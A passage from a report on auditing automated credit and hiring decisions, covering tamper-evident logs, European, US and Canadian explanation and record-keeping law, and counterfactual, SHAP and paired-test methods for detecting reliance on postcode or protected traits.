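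*FunnelAudit* tried every permitted combination of switches for 258,809 cases from three datasets. It counted a component as responsible if switching it off changed the outcome, either alone or after other changes that had left the outcome the same. Switching off one component at a time found at most 7.45% of the responsible components. The definition is broad. A component that matters only after three others are off seems less responsible than one that matters by itself, so *FunnelAudit* gives it a lower degree of responsibility. It leaves questions of intent and liability to the body reviewing the case.

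The method depends on recomputing every later stage after each change. If auditors switched off a routine but kept the old combined list, they would be testing a system that never existed. A lender would therefore need to archive the filter, the index and the lending rules along with the model. Trying every combination becomes impractical as the number of components grows, since nine switches have 512 possible settings and thirty have more than a billion.

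### Tamper-evident logs

A rerun can only be as reliable as the log, and a lender that expects a lawsuit has a reason to edit it. Cryptography makes such edits detectable. A hash function H turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same one. In a tamper-evident log, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

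hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the nth entry and hₙ is its fingerprint. If the lender altered entry 500, that entry's fingerprint and every later one would change. A lender that alone held the log could recompute them all, so the protection depends on giving fingerprints to someone else. If a regulator received the latest fingerprint every evening, the fingerprints in a rewritten log would no longer match the regulator's copies.

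*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) presents a prototype for credit decisions. For each decision, it creates a digitally signed packet containing the inputs, the output, the time, the model's identifier and an explanation. It then combines the packets' fingerprints in groups of 32 and repeats the process on the results until one fingerprint represents the whole log. This structure, called a Merkle tree, needs three levels for 10,000 decisions. An auditor can use it to check that one applicant's packet belongs to the log without seeing anyone else's data.

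Kareem and Çeliktaş point out that an organisation can wait for a complaint and then choose whichever explanation method makes it look least biased. Storing the explanation in a signed packet at the time of the decision prevents this, although the lender could still choose a flattering method in advance.

Tamper-evident logs show that nobody has changed an entry since an outsider received its fingerprint, but not that the entry was true. If the lender recorded the wrong postcode index, the log preserves the mistake. The log also can't reveal a decision that the lender never logged. Including the fingerprint of the applicant's record in each rejection letter would help, because the lender couldn't later deny that the record existed or substitute another.

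Kareem and Çeliktaş assume that whoever issues the packets is honest, and one of their own experiments shows why this matters. Their system requires the lender to publish a diagram of how traits such as sex may affect decisions, marking which routes are acceptable. It then calculates the share of applicants who would get a different decision if their sex changed along the unacceptable routes alone. In a simulation of a lender that discriminated directly against women, this share was 43% with a correct diagram. When the researchers left the direct route out of the diagram, the share fell to 1.2%, well below their 5% limit for compliance. Packets tied to the faulty diagram would still pass every cryptographic check.

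Logs full of personal data also create a privacy problem. A lender can put only the fingerprints in the permanent log and store the data separately, so that it can delete the data when the law requires. Once it deletes the data, the fingerprints still prove that the records existed, but nobody can rerun the decisions.

### When a supplier holds the evidence

The organisation that has to explain a decision may not have the records it needs. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes decisions that emerge from a chain of models, data sources, software services and human interventions, often controlled by different companies. A company that connects its software to an outside AI service often logs what it sent and what came back, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, the settings, the thresholds or any processing of the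 answer. The service may update or replace the model at any time, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

Our lender can log the index value and edition it received from the data broker, which is enough to rerun its own model and tell the applicant that her postcode took 45 points off her score. But only the broker can explain why her neighbourhood scored so badly. The broker may have counted defaults from ten years ago or put her street in the wrong area.

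The lender can avoid some of this by using its contract to require the broker to number every edition, keep old ones for as long as applicants can complain, give notice of changes, and rerun disputed values on request. It has much more bargaining power before it signs than after a complaint arrives. A small lender buying from a dominant broker may have little even before signing, which is one reason the law matters.

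### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people some rights to an explanation. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make these decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

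These provisions left it unclear who had to explain a decision when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the other company draws strongly on the score. The duty to explain can therefore fall on the company that calculated the score and knows how it works.

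The Court said more about the content of an explanation in February 2025, in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated check. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An Austrian court ruled, in a final decision, that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to explain the logic of the check. The agency still didn't give her an explanation, so she had to go back to court to enforce the ruling. That court asked the CJEU what the agency had to do in practice.

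The agency must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", as the CJEU put it in its press release. The description must let the customer understand which of her personal data the agency used and how. It must also be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that the agency might instead tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which resembles a counterfactual explanation.

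The words "actually applied" make record-keeping important. Even if the August explanation in our example describes the summer version accurately, the lender did not apply that version to the applicant. A lender that has deleted the spring version may be unable to give her the explanation she is entitled to. The GDPR doesn't list the model versions or logs that a company must keep, but the ruling gives companies a strong reason to keep them.

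Dun & Bradstreet had also objected that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the Court ruled that a company that believes the information includes a trade secret must submit it to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The officials or judges can examine the material in private, so someone independent of the lender sees it even though the applicant may not. The ruling does not allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access where trade secrets were at stake. The authority or court has a role similar to that of the adjudicator Casper and colleagues wanted for disputes over auditors' access.

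Within two weeks, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) issued a March 2025 circular alerting the trade association for financial service providers to the ruling. Austrian credit agencies would therefore find it hard to claim they didn't know about it.

### The EU AI Act

The GDPR mostly leaves record-keeping to the company, but the AI Act makes it a duty. The Act divides its duties between the developer that puts a system on the market and the "deployer" that uses it. Our lender built its own model, so it has both sets of duties. The European Commission's page on the *AI Act* lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the high-risk uses, which face the strictest rules short of a ban.

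Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. Because the article has no such list for credit models, a lender could argue that its logs comply even though they omit the cut-off or the edition of the postcode index. An auditor should ask for each record by name instead of asking whether the logs meet Article 12.

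Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep them with the documents that financial services law already requires. Because the duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, it is seriously limited where a supplier runs the system. Article 19 places a similar duty on the developer, also only for logs under its control. Six months is also short. A job applicant who learned a year later that the hiring model was faulty might find that the employer had lawfully deleted the evidence.

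Article 13 requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, known risks and limits and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs. They must also describe any technical ability the system has to help explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a developer can comply without supplying SHAP values or any other particular kind of explanation. The developer owes this information to the deployer, so a rejected applicant has no claim to it under this article.

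Article 86 of the Act lets the applicant herself ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must rest on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk because of its use, and must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it could help an applicant whose rejection a loan officer had approved after reading the score.

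Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, concludes that the article matters only when a person has no right to an explanation under the GDPR. The consumer organisation BEUC wants the two rights to require the same quality of explanation. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling should guide the meaning of "meaningful" in both laws. This reading is reasonable because the two provisions have similar wording and purpose, but the ruling interpreted only the GDPR.

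The EU has delayed most of these duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. The Act's Articles 12, 13, 19 and 26 now apply to credit scoring and other uses on its high-risk list from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

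The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before then would probably face the argument that no system yet qualifies as high-risk.

The Act will cover a high-risk system already in use on the new start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A lender could therefore introduce a model in 2027 and keep it outside the high-risk rules by leaving its design alone. A lender that retrains its model every few months may lose this exemption if retraining counts as a significant change of design.

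### The United States and Canada

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons to be specific, so a lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. This requirement, like the European ruling, would rule out the August explanation in our example.

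The American duty is also narrower because a lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "postcode index" might be an acceptable reason without any account of how the index works. But Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer applications and related records for 25 months after notifying the applicant, much longer than the AI Act's minimum of six months. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also lets the applicant obtain the report and dispute errors in it.

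Guidance from regulators is less stable than the law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published circulars in 2022 and 2023 telling lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse vague reasons. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents on many subjects. An auditor should check whether a circular is still in effect before citing it, and base findings on the Act and Regulation B, which don't depend on the guidance.

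Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, treats records as part of risk management. In Guideline E-23, which was published in September 2025 and takes effect on 1 May 2027, the supervisor expects federally regulated banks and insurers to keep an inventory of their models, including AI models and those bought from suppliers. It also expects them to manage each model from design to retirement, with closer control of riskier ones. The inventory would help an auditor find out which version was in use on a given day. The guideline gives a rejected applicant no right to see the inventory or get an explanation, because its purpose is to protect the institution from the risks of its own models.

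### Evidence that people can test

Most of these laws focus on giving the applicant reasons. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that reasons alone don't let an applicant challenge a decision. If the lender tells her that her postcode index was too low, she can't check the figure, find out whether a different index would have changed the outcome, or compare herself with similar applicants. The lender also chooses what the explanation contains. Stewart therefore wants people to have "evidentiary rights", meaning access to evidence they can test before going to court.

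A challenge can still fail after someone gets the evidence. There may be nowhere to appeal, the appeal body may have no clear standard for deciding, or a successful appeal may change nothing. The last of these happened to the Dun & Bradstreet customer, who won a final judgment and still had no explanation.

Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. Among cases that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, compared with one of 11 for people with no access. The evidence could also come from outside the model. In a case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, an American employment regulator examined outcomes across many applicants and showed that the hiring software rejected older people. The company settled for $365,000.

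These figures are weak evidence of how much access helps, because people with strong cases are more likely to find good lawyers, who are more likely to obtain evidence. Stewart acknowledges this and doesn't claim that access caused the successes. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which would tend to put stronger cases in that group. One person coded all the cases, and 17 of the 28 without access were still unresolved. In six cases against online platforms, the plaintiffs had full evidence but still lost, because American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

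Stewart's main argument for evidentiary rights, which doesn't depend on these figures, is that a fair procedure lets people present evidence, and that they can't present what they can't obtain. The proposed remedy is a right to submit changed inputs and see whether the decision changes, without seeing the model. In our example, the applicant could enter an average postcode index into the spring version and see her score rise from 580 to 625, which would be direct evidence that the postcode decided her case. If the lender let her test only the summer version, she would get 595 and probably give up. The right is therefore of little use unless the lender has kept the old model.

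The Dun & Bradstreet ruling suggests telling people how different data would have changed the result, but this is more limited than letting them choose what to test. A lender that picks the example could tell an applicant how much more income she needed and never mention her postcode. Lenders might reply that unlimited tests would help people copy the model or game it. Stewart suggests that licensed representatives could run the tests in high-stakes areas, which would limit both risks. Even then, one applicant's tests would show only how the model treats her. To establish that it treats her ethnic group worse, she would need data about other applicants, or an auditor who has them.

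An explanation would still help her decide what to test, especially if the model had many inputs. Changing them one at a time would be slow, and she might miss an effect that appears only when two change together. Explanations can be unreliable, but if one pointed her to the wrong input, she would soon find out by testing the archived model.

An explanation can also help her decide whether to complain. BEUC stresses that people need to recognise a possible breach of their rights before they can report it. It cites a second CJEU case, *Ligue des droits humains*, about a Belgian man who was refused a security clearance and wanted to see the data the police held about him. The Court held that people in his position need enough information to decide whether it is worth going to court. If debt really was the main reason, our applicant may prefer to pay it off and apply again, but if it was her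 postcode, she has grounds for a complaint and knows which records to ask for.

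## Using explanations to test a model

Explanations can add to plain testing by revealing something that rejection counts miss, or by revealing it with fewer queries.

### Equal outcomes for different reasons

Suppose the lender uses a simple formula and approves anyone who scores 0 or above:

score = 2 × income − 2 × debt + 1 × postcode index − 1

All three inputs are in standardised units, so 0 is the average among applicants and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

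Now suppose the applicants come from two ethnic groups of equal size, with the same debts and the same spread of incomes. People in group A earn on average half a unit more than the overall mean, but all live in areas with an index of −1. People in group B earn on average half a unit less than the mean and all live in areas with an index of +1. Group A gains an average of one point from income and loses one point from postcode, and for group B it is the other way round. The two groups' scores have the same distribution, so their rejection rates are equal at any cut-off. An auditor who compared only rejection rates would find no difference between the groups, but a breakdown of the scores would show that everyone in group A loses a point because of where they live.

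Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) prove in *Beyond Demographic Parity* that if feature attributions have the same distribution in two groups, the predictions do too. Predictions can also match when the attributions differ, because the differences can cancel out. Their test trains a second model to guess people's group from their attributions alone. If it guesses better than chance, the original model doesn't meet the paper's definition of equal treatment, and the attributions most useful for guessing show which inputs are responsible. A later thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), reports that this test caught violations in synthetic and real data where comparing outcomes had wrongly suggested compliance.

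This definition of equal treatment is strict. A lender that scored people on income alone would fail the test if one group earned more, although few people would object to a lender considering income. The auditor still has to judge whether the input is a fair basis for the decision.

Looking only at the attribution for ethnicity isn't enough, because the lender's model doesn't use ethnicity. That attribution would be zero even if the postcode index were a proxy for ethnicity. Mougan and colleagues show that a model's output can depend statistically on a protected trait even when that trait's attribution is zero for everyone.

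### Finding an effect with one counterfactual

Yadav and colleagues worked out how many queries explanations can save. In their protocol, the auditor and the provider agree on a type of explanation. The auditor then submits an application, and the provider returns the decision and an explanation. The auditor either submits another application or stops and answers the audit question, which here is whether changing the postcode alone can ever change a decision.

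The auditor chooses a tolerance ε and an acceptable risk of error δ. If the decision changes in more than a fraction ε of all pairs of applications that differ only in postcode, the auditor must answer yes with probability at least 1 − δ. If the decision never changes, the auditor must always answer no. The protocol guarantees nothing for effects rarer than ε, because any finite number of queries might miss them.

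Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs. If postcode changes the decision in a fraction ε of pairs, the chance that n random pairs all miss the effect is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of catching an effect present in 1% of pairs, the auditor needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes 299 pairs, or 598 queries. An effect present in 0.1% of pairs takes 2,995 pairs.

With counterfactual explanations, one query is enough for a linear model like the lender's. Take an applicant with an income of 1, a debt of 3 and a postcode index of 2. Her score is 2 − 6 + 2 − 1 = −3, so the lender rejects her. The nearest application that the model would approve is at about (1.67, 2.33, 2.33), where her income is 0.67 higher, her debt 0.67 lower and her postcode index 0.33 higher. Because the index changed, the auditor can answer yes without another query.

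This works because the applications that score exactly 0 form a flat surface between approvals and rejections. The shortest route from any point to a flat surface meets it at a right angle, and in a linear model the weights give that direction. If x is the application, x′ its counterfactual and w the list of weights, then:

x′ − x = −(score ÷ sum of squared weights) × w = (3 ÷ 9) × (2, −2, 1) ≈ (0.67, −0.67, 0.33)

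An input with a weight of zero stays where it is, and every other input moves.

The auditor can confirm the result with two ordinary queries. At the new income and debt, the model approves an application with an index of 2.33. If the auditor puts the index back to 2, the score falls to about −0.33 and the model rejects the application. The two applications differ only in postcode, so this is direct evidence that postcode affects the decision.

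This check works for any model if the counterfactual is the nearest one. Putting the postcode back produces an application closer to the original, so the model must give it the original decision. But a counterfactual that leaves the postcode unchanged rules out an effect of postcode only if the model is linear. A nonlinear model might ignore postcode for this applicant and use it for people with less debt.

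The result describes the model but doesn't show that postcode decided this applicant's case. With her income and debt, she would need an index of 5 to be approved, and hardly any neighbourhood would be five standard deviations above average. To examine her case, the auditor can request a search for a counterfactual in which only the postcode may change. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) uses the success rate of such restricted searches to measure how necessary an input's value was for an output.

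The auditor also has to specify that "nearest" means the shortest straight-line distance, with every input free to change. A lender that wants to give applicants practical advice may prefer to change as few inputs as possible. It could tell this applicant to reduce her debt by 1.5 units, which would also bring her score to 0. This would leave the postcode index unchanged, so an auditor who applied the one-query test to the advice would wrongly conclude that postcode didn't matter. The same would happen if the lender's software kept postcodes fixed because people can't easily move house.

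One counterfactual also reveals a linear model's entire decision rule. The auditor knows the direction of the boundary and one point on it, and can work out from these that the lender approves whenever 2 × income − 2 × debt + postcode index is at least 1. The auditor can then calculate how often postcode changes the decision without making further queries. A simple "yes" to whether the model uses postcode would not distinguish a trivial weight from a large one. The lender may not welcome this disclosure, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient auditor has to learn part of a model that the provider wants to keep confidential.

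### Anchors and decision paths

Other explanations save fewer queries. An auditor of a linear model can start with every possible set of weights and rule out those inconsistent with the provider's answers. An anchor is a condition under which the decision almost always stays the same. It speeds up this process by giving the auditor the decisions on extra applications without more queries.

In the worst case, anchors don't help. If a linear model has no constant term, multiplying all of someone's inputs by the same positive number never changes the decision. An anchor that covered only such multiples would be true but would give the auditor no new information. The auditor would then need about as many queries as without explanations, and that number grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

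Typical anchors are more useful. Yadav and colleagues trained linear models on public data about incomes, credit defaults and forest types, and took up to 30 extra examples from each anchor. On the income data, the auditor got a better estimate of the weights with anchors than it could without them, and used less than half as many queries.

For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision. The auditor looks for the postcode in the path. If it isn't there, the auditor changes one of the other inputs so that the next application takes a different branch, and tries again. In the worst case this means exploring the whole tree, so the number of queries grows with the number of nodes (the questions and end points in the tree). The averages over 1,000 runs were much lower:

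| Data and maximum depth of tree | Feature tested | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 9 | Sex | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Income, 15 | Sex | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, 9 | Sex | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, 15 | Sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest type, 15 | Wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

Paths saved the most queries where random testing took longest to find an effect. They saved few on the forest data, where random testing needed only nine queries.

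The comparison slightly favours paths, because the path search stops as soon as the feature appears in a path, whereas random testing continues until a decision changes. A tree can split on sex and still reach the same decision on both branches. An auditor who finds the postcode in a path should therefore change the postcode and check whether the decision changes.

These results assume that the provider tells the truth and that the auditor knows the type of model, such as a linear model or a decision tree. Many audits meet neither condition. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) proves that checking the explanations of a distrusted provider can take an impractically large number of queries.

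### What a SHAP value measures

A counterfactual shows what would change a decision. A SHAP value answers a different question, which is how much an input contributed to the gap between this applicant's score and the average score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the method on a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members:

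φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the SHAP value of input i and F is the set of all inputs. The sum covers every subset S of the inputs other than i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the expected score given only the applicant's values for the inputs in S.

Someone who knows nothing about the applicant would expect the average score. As they learn her income, debt and postcode one at a time, their expectation changes until it reaches her actual score. The change from each input can depend on the order, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before input i.

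For a linear model with independent inputs, the formula reduces to:

φᵢ = weight × (value − average value)

For the applicant at (1, 3, 2), the SHAP values are +2 for income, −6 for debt and +2 for postcode. They add up to −2, which is the difference between the average score of −1 and her score of −3. Her postcode raised her score compared with the average applicant's, and debt was the main reason for her low score.

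Because SHAP compares people with the average, an input can have a large value without affecting the decision. This applicant's postcode added two points, but she would still have been rejected with an average postcode. In contrast, an applicant at (1, 0.5, 0) scores exactly 0 and is approved. Her SHAP value for postcode is zero because her postcode index is average, but the lender would reject her if that index were even slightly lower.

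A SHAP value can also differ greatly from the effect of changing the input when a model's inputs interact. Suppose another lender deducts 12 points from applicants who have both high debt and a bad postcode, and nothing from anyone else. Half of all applicants have high debt and, independently, half have a bad postcode, so the average deduction is 3 points. For someone with both, learning about the debt first raises the expected deduction from 3 to 6, and then learning the postcode raises it from 6 to 12. In the other order, the postcode adds 3 points and the debt adds 6. SHAP averages the two orders and assigns −4.5 points to each input, although a better postcode alone would restore all 12.

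*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for flexible models such as neural networks, SHAP can be no better than guessing at predicting whether changing an input would raise the output.

### Which decisions did a protected trait change?

An auditor may want to find the individuals whose decisions depended on a protected trait, for example so that the company can reconsider those decisions. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) compared ways of doing this. As a stand-in for a real hiring system, Barach trained a simple statistical model on American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, and treated a positive prediction as advancing a job candidate. The model could use sex, race and whether someone was aged 40 or over.

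For each person, Barach replaced these traits with those of a privileged group and ran the model again. The difference between the two scores is the counterfactual shift. The decision changed between the two runs in 8.0% of cases, but only 0.90% were people who had been rejected and would have advanced with the privileged traits. The rest had advanced and would have been rejected.

Barach then tested how well several measures identified the changed decisions. The study reports each measure's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random changed decision above a random unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

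| Measure | AUC |
|---|---|
| Share of the total attribution that belongs to protected traits | 0.265 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Closeness of the score to the cut-off | 0.883 |
| Size of the counterfactual shift | 0.963 |

The attribution share did worse than guessing because it does not measure how far a candidate is from the cut-off. Protected traits can make up most of the attribution for a candidate who is far below the cut-off and would be rejected anyway, while a small contribution from those traits can decide the outcome for someone just below it.

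The study is weaker evidence against SHAP than this suggests, because it tested only the protected traits' share of the total attribution, not their SHAP values. For a linear score, those values sum to exactly the counterfactual shift if both use the same baseline. Dividing that sum by the total attribution discards the information about how many points the traits moved the score.

The shift's high AUC also partly reflects how Barach defined a changed decision, which used the same two scores as the shift. The AUC is below 1 because a large shift far from the cut-off doesn't change the decision. Barach recommends ranking decisions by the size of the shift, and found that reviewing the top 5% would catch 55% of the people the traits had harmed, compared with 6% for a review based on group membership. But an auditor who has run the model twice already knows which decisions changed and can list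 the harmed candidates.

One of Barach's examples shows why the auditor should rely on the second run rather than on an itemised explanation. A rejected candidate scored 28.1. With the privileged traits, the same candidate would have scored 66.3 and advanced, a difference of about 38 points. The explanation attributed 9.83 points of the loss to sex, 7.16 to age and 4.52 to race, which together account for only about 21.5 of the 38 points. Barach calculated these attributions from a linear approximation of the scores, which can miss part of the effect.

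Running the model twice reveals only the effects of the inputs that the auditor changes. When Barach corrected every decision that changed, women's rate of advancing rose from 8% of men's rate to 45%, still far below the four-fifths standard in American hiring. The model also used education and working hours, which differ between men and women in the census data. For our lender, changing the applicant's ethnicity would do nothing because the model doesn't use it, so the auditor has to change the postcode.

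### Choosing a test

A paired test is usually the best choice when the auditor already suspects a particular input. It works on any model, needs no explanation from the provider, and directly shows whether changing the input changes the decision. Anyone with access to the same version of the model can repeat it. It requires many queries when the effect is rare or there are many inputs to check. Testing thirty inputs with 299 pairs each would take almost 18,000 queries. Bilodeau and colleagues also favour repeated queries over attributions for such questions, but in their example it takes about 20,000 queries to find out reliably whether small changes to any of ten inputs affect a model's output.

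A counterfactual can find a rare effect much faster, and for a linear model it covers all thirty inputs at once. It also gives the auditor a concrete pair of applications to show the lender. The main difficulty is finding the nearest counterfactual. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes that the computation needed varies greatly with the type of model. If the provider's software returns a counterfactual that is close but not the nearest, a change in the postcode may not have been needed to change the decision, so the auditor should always restore the original postcode and run the model again.

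Attributions are most useful when the auditor doesn't yet know what to look for. SHAP values for a few thousand past applicants could show that the postcode index lowers one group's scores much more than another's, even if the rejection rates are equal. Attributions are a poor basis for claiming that an input determined an applicant's outcome.

An auditor who only wants to measure the gap between groups may not need to explain individual decisions. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a method in which the auditor submits one person from each group and learns only the difference between the two decisions. The results can also show where the gap is widest, for example among people with low incomes, although the paper warns that this doesn't mean income causes the gap. The method is meant to reveal less about the model than ordinary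 queries do. With two groups and yes-or-no decisions, the protection is partial, because a difference of zero hides whether both people were approved or both rejected, but any other difference reveals both decisions.

The auditor can also combine the methods. For the lender, the auditor might use SHAP values to identify postcode as worth investigating, then use a counterfactual to quickly find a pair of applications that differ only in postcode and get different decisions. The auditor could then rerun past applications with an average postcode index to count how many decisions change. The final report should base its findings on the pairs and the reruns, because the lender can't dismiss them by criticising the explanation method.

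## Testing whether a post-hoc explanation can be relied on

Auditors can often test a model directly instead of relying on an explanation. But a lender may have deleted the old model and kept only the explanation it sent an applicant. Or the law may require an explanation, which the auditor then has to assess. In both cases, the auditor needs to know the explanation's faithfulness, or how well it matches what the model does.

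No single score can establish whether a post-hoc explanation is reliable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, reports that common measures of faithfulness often conflict, so the method that ranks highest on one may rank lowest on another. An auditor can learn more from a series of checks, each designed to detect a particular failure.

### Changing the settings

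A SHAP value measures how far an input moves a score from an average, so the analyst has to choose which group's average to use. In the lender's linear model, income has a weight of 2, and its SHAP value is 2 × (income − average income). Suppose incomes have risen since the lender set its units, so that average income is now 0.5 among all applicants and 2.0 among approved applicants. An applicant with an income of 1 then gets a SHAP value for income of +1.0 when compared with all applicants and −2.0 when compared with approved applicants.

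This choice can change the main reason for a rejection. Suppose her debt is 0.5, her postcode index is −0.5, and both groups average 0 on these two inputs. Her score is 2 − 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the lender rejects her. Debt contributes −1.0 and postcode −0.5 in both comparisons. Her debt is the main reason for the rejection when she is compared with all applicants, but her income is the main reason when she is compared with approved applicants.

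American lenders have a similar choice. The official commentary on Regulation B, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, lets a lender pick its reasons by comparing an applicant's points for each factor with the average for either all applicants or those at or slightly above the passing score. It also forbids omitting any principal reason, but which factors are principal can depend on the comparison. Two lenders with identical models could apparently both comply and give the same applicant different reasons.

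Both attributions for the applicant's income are correct, but they answer different questions. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues that the comparison group should fit the question. If the applicant asks why others got loans and she didn't, the analyst should compare her with people who got loans. Sarpong and Commey consider an explanation a failure only if the analyst doesn't name the comparison group or presents the result as the one true attribution.

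An auditor should therefore recompute the explanation with comparison groups that really differ. In *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), the SHAP values of a very simple linear model changed drastically when the comparison data changed from a row of zeros to 100 random points between 0 and 10. In contrast, *RelShap* (2026) reports a negligible difference between using the training data and using the full dataset, as long as the two have similar distributions. So swapping one random sample of applicants for another is a much weaker test than swapping all applicants for approved ones.

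SHAP repeatedly treats some of the applicant's inputs as unknown and fills them in. When inputs are correlated, the choice of how to fill them in also affects the explanation. The "interventional" version uses values from people chosen at random. The "conditional" version uses values only from people who match the applicant on the inputs it treats as known. Suppose that ethnic groups A and B are the same size, that everyone in A lives in an area with an index of −1 and everyone in B in an area with an index of +1, and that income and debt are unrelated to ethnicity. The auditor adds ethnicity to the data as a column that the model does not use. For someone in group A, the interventional version assigns −1 to postcode and 0 to ethnicity. The conditional version assigns −0.5 to each, because knowing her ethnicity is enough to work out her index.

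An auditor could wrongly take the 0 to show that the model treats the groups alike, or the −0.5 to show that it uses ethnicity. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend using the interventional version by default, and also discussing the conditional one where the correlation is a lasting feature of the data.

### Running the same explanation again

SHAP values can also change between runs on the same model and case. An exact calculation covers every subset of the inputs, which takes too long for most models, so the software usually estimates the values by sampling. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on the same models and cases, each time drawing a new sample of 100 comparison cases, a size often used in official SHAP tutorials. For one neural network, on a dataset of 45,000 credit records, the most important feature differed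 in 42.9% of the pairs of runs, so a lender that ran SHAP again could have given an applicant a different main reason for the same decision.

The problem was much smaller on two datasets with fewer than 1,000 records each, where the same kind of network kept the same leading feature in about 96% of runs. The 42.9% figure is therefore not a general error rate for SHAP, but an auditor can't know in advance how stable the rankings will be in a given case. Hwang and colleagues also found unstable rankings where the model was nearly certain, so a confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation.

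Stable explanations can still be wrong. One technique replaces the comparison cases with a few typical ones, which made repeated runs much more alike. But on the same credit data, its top three features differed substantially from those computed with the full training data in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. Auditors should therefore check a stable explanation against a larger calculation as well as against repeated runs.

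Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting how explanations vary across runs. This can take a long time, as a single run over 9,000 cases took them about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor. Our lender avoids this problem because it doesn't need to sample. Its three inputs have only eight subsets, and it can use every past applicant for comparison.

### When methods disagree

Different methods can also give different explanations of the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into this. One interviewee described a loan denial in which one method treated a bankruptcy as a reason for the denial and another treated it as a reason against it. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on American court data, 10 of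 the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict.

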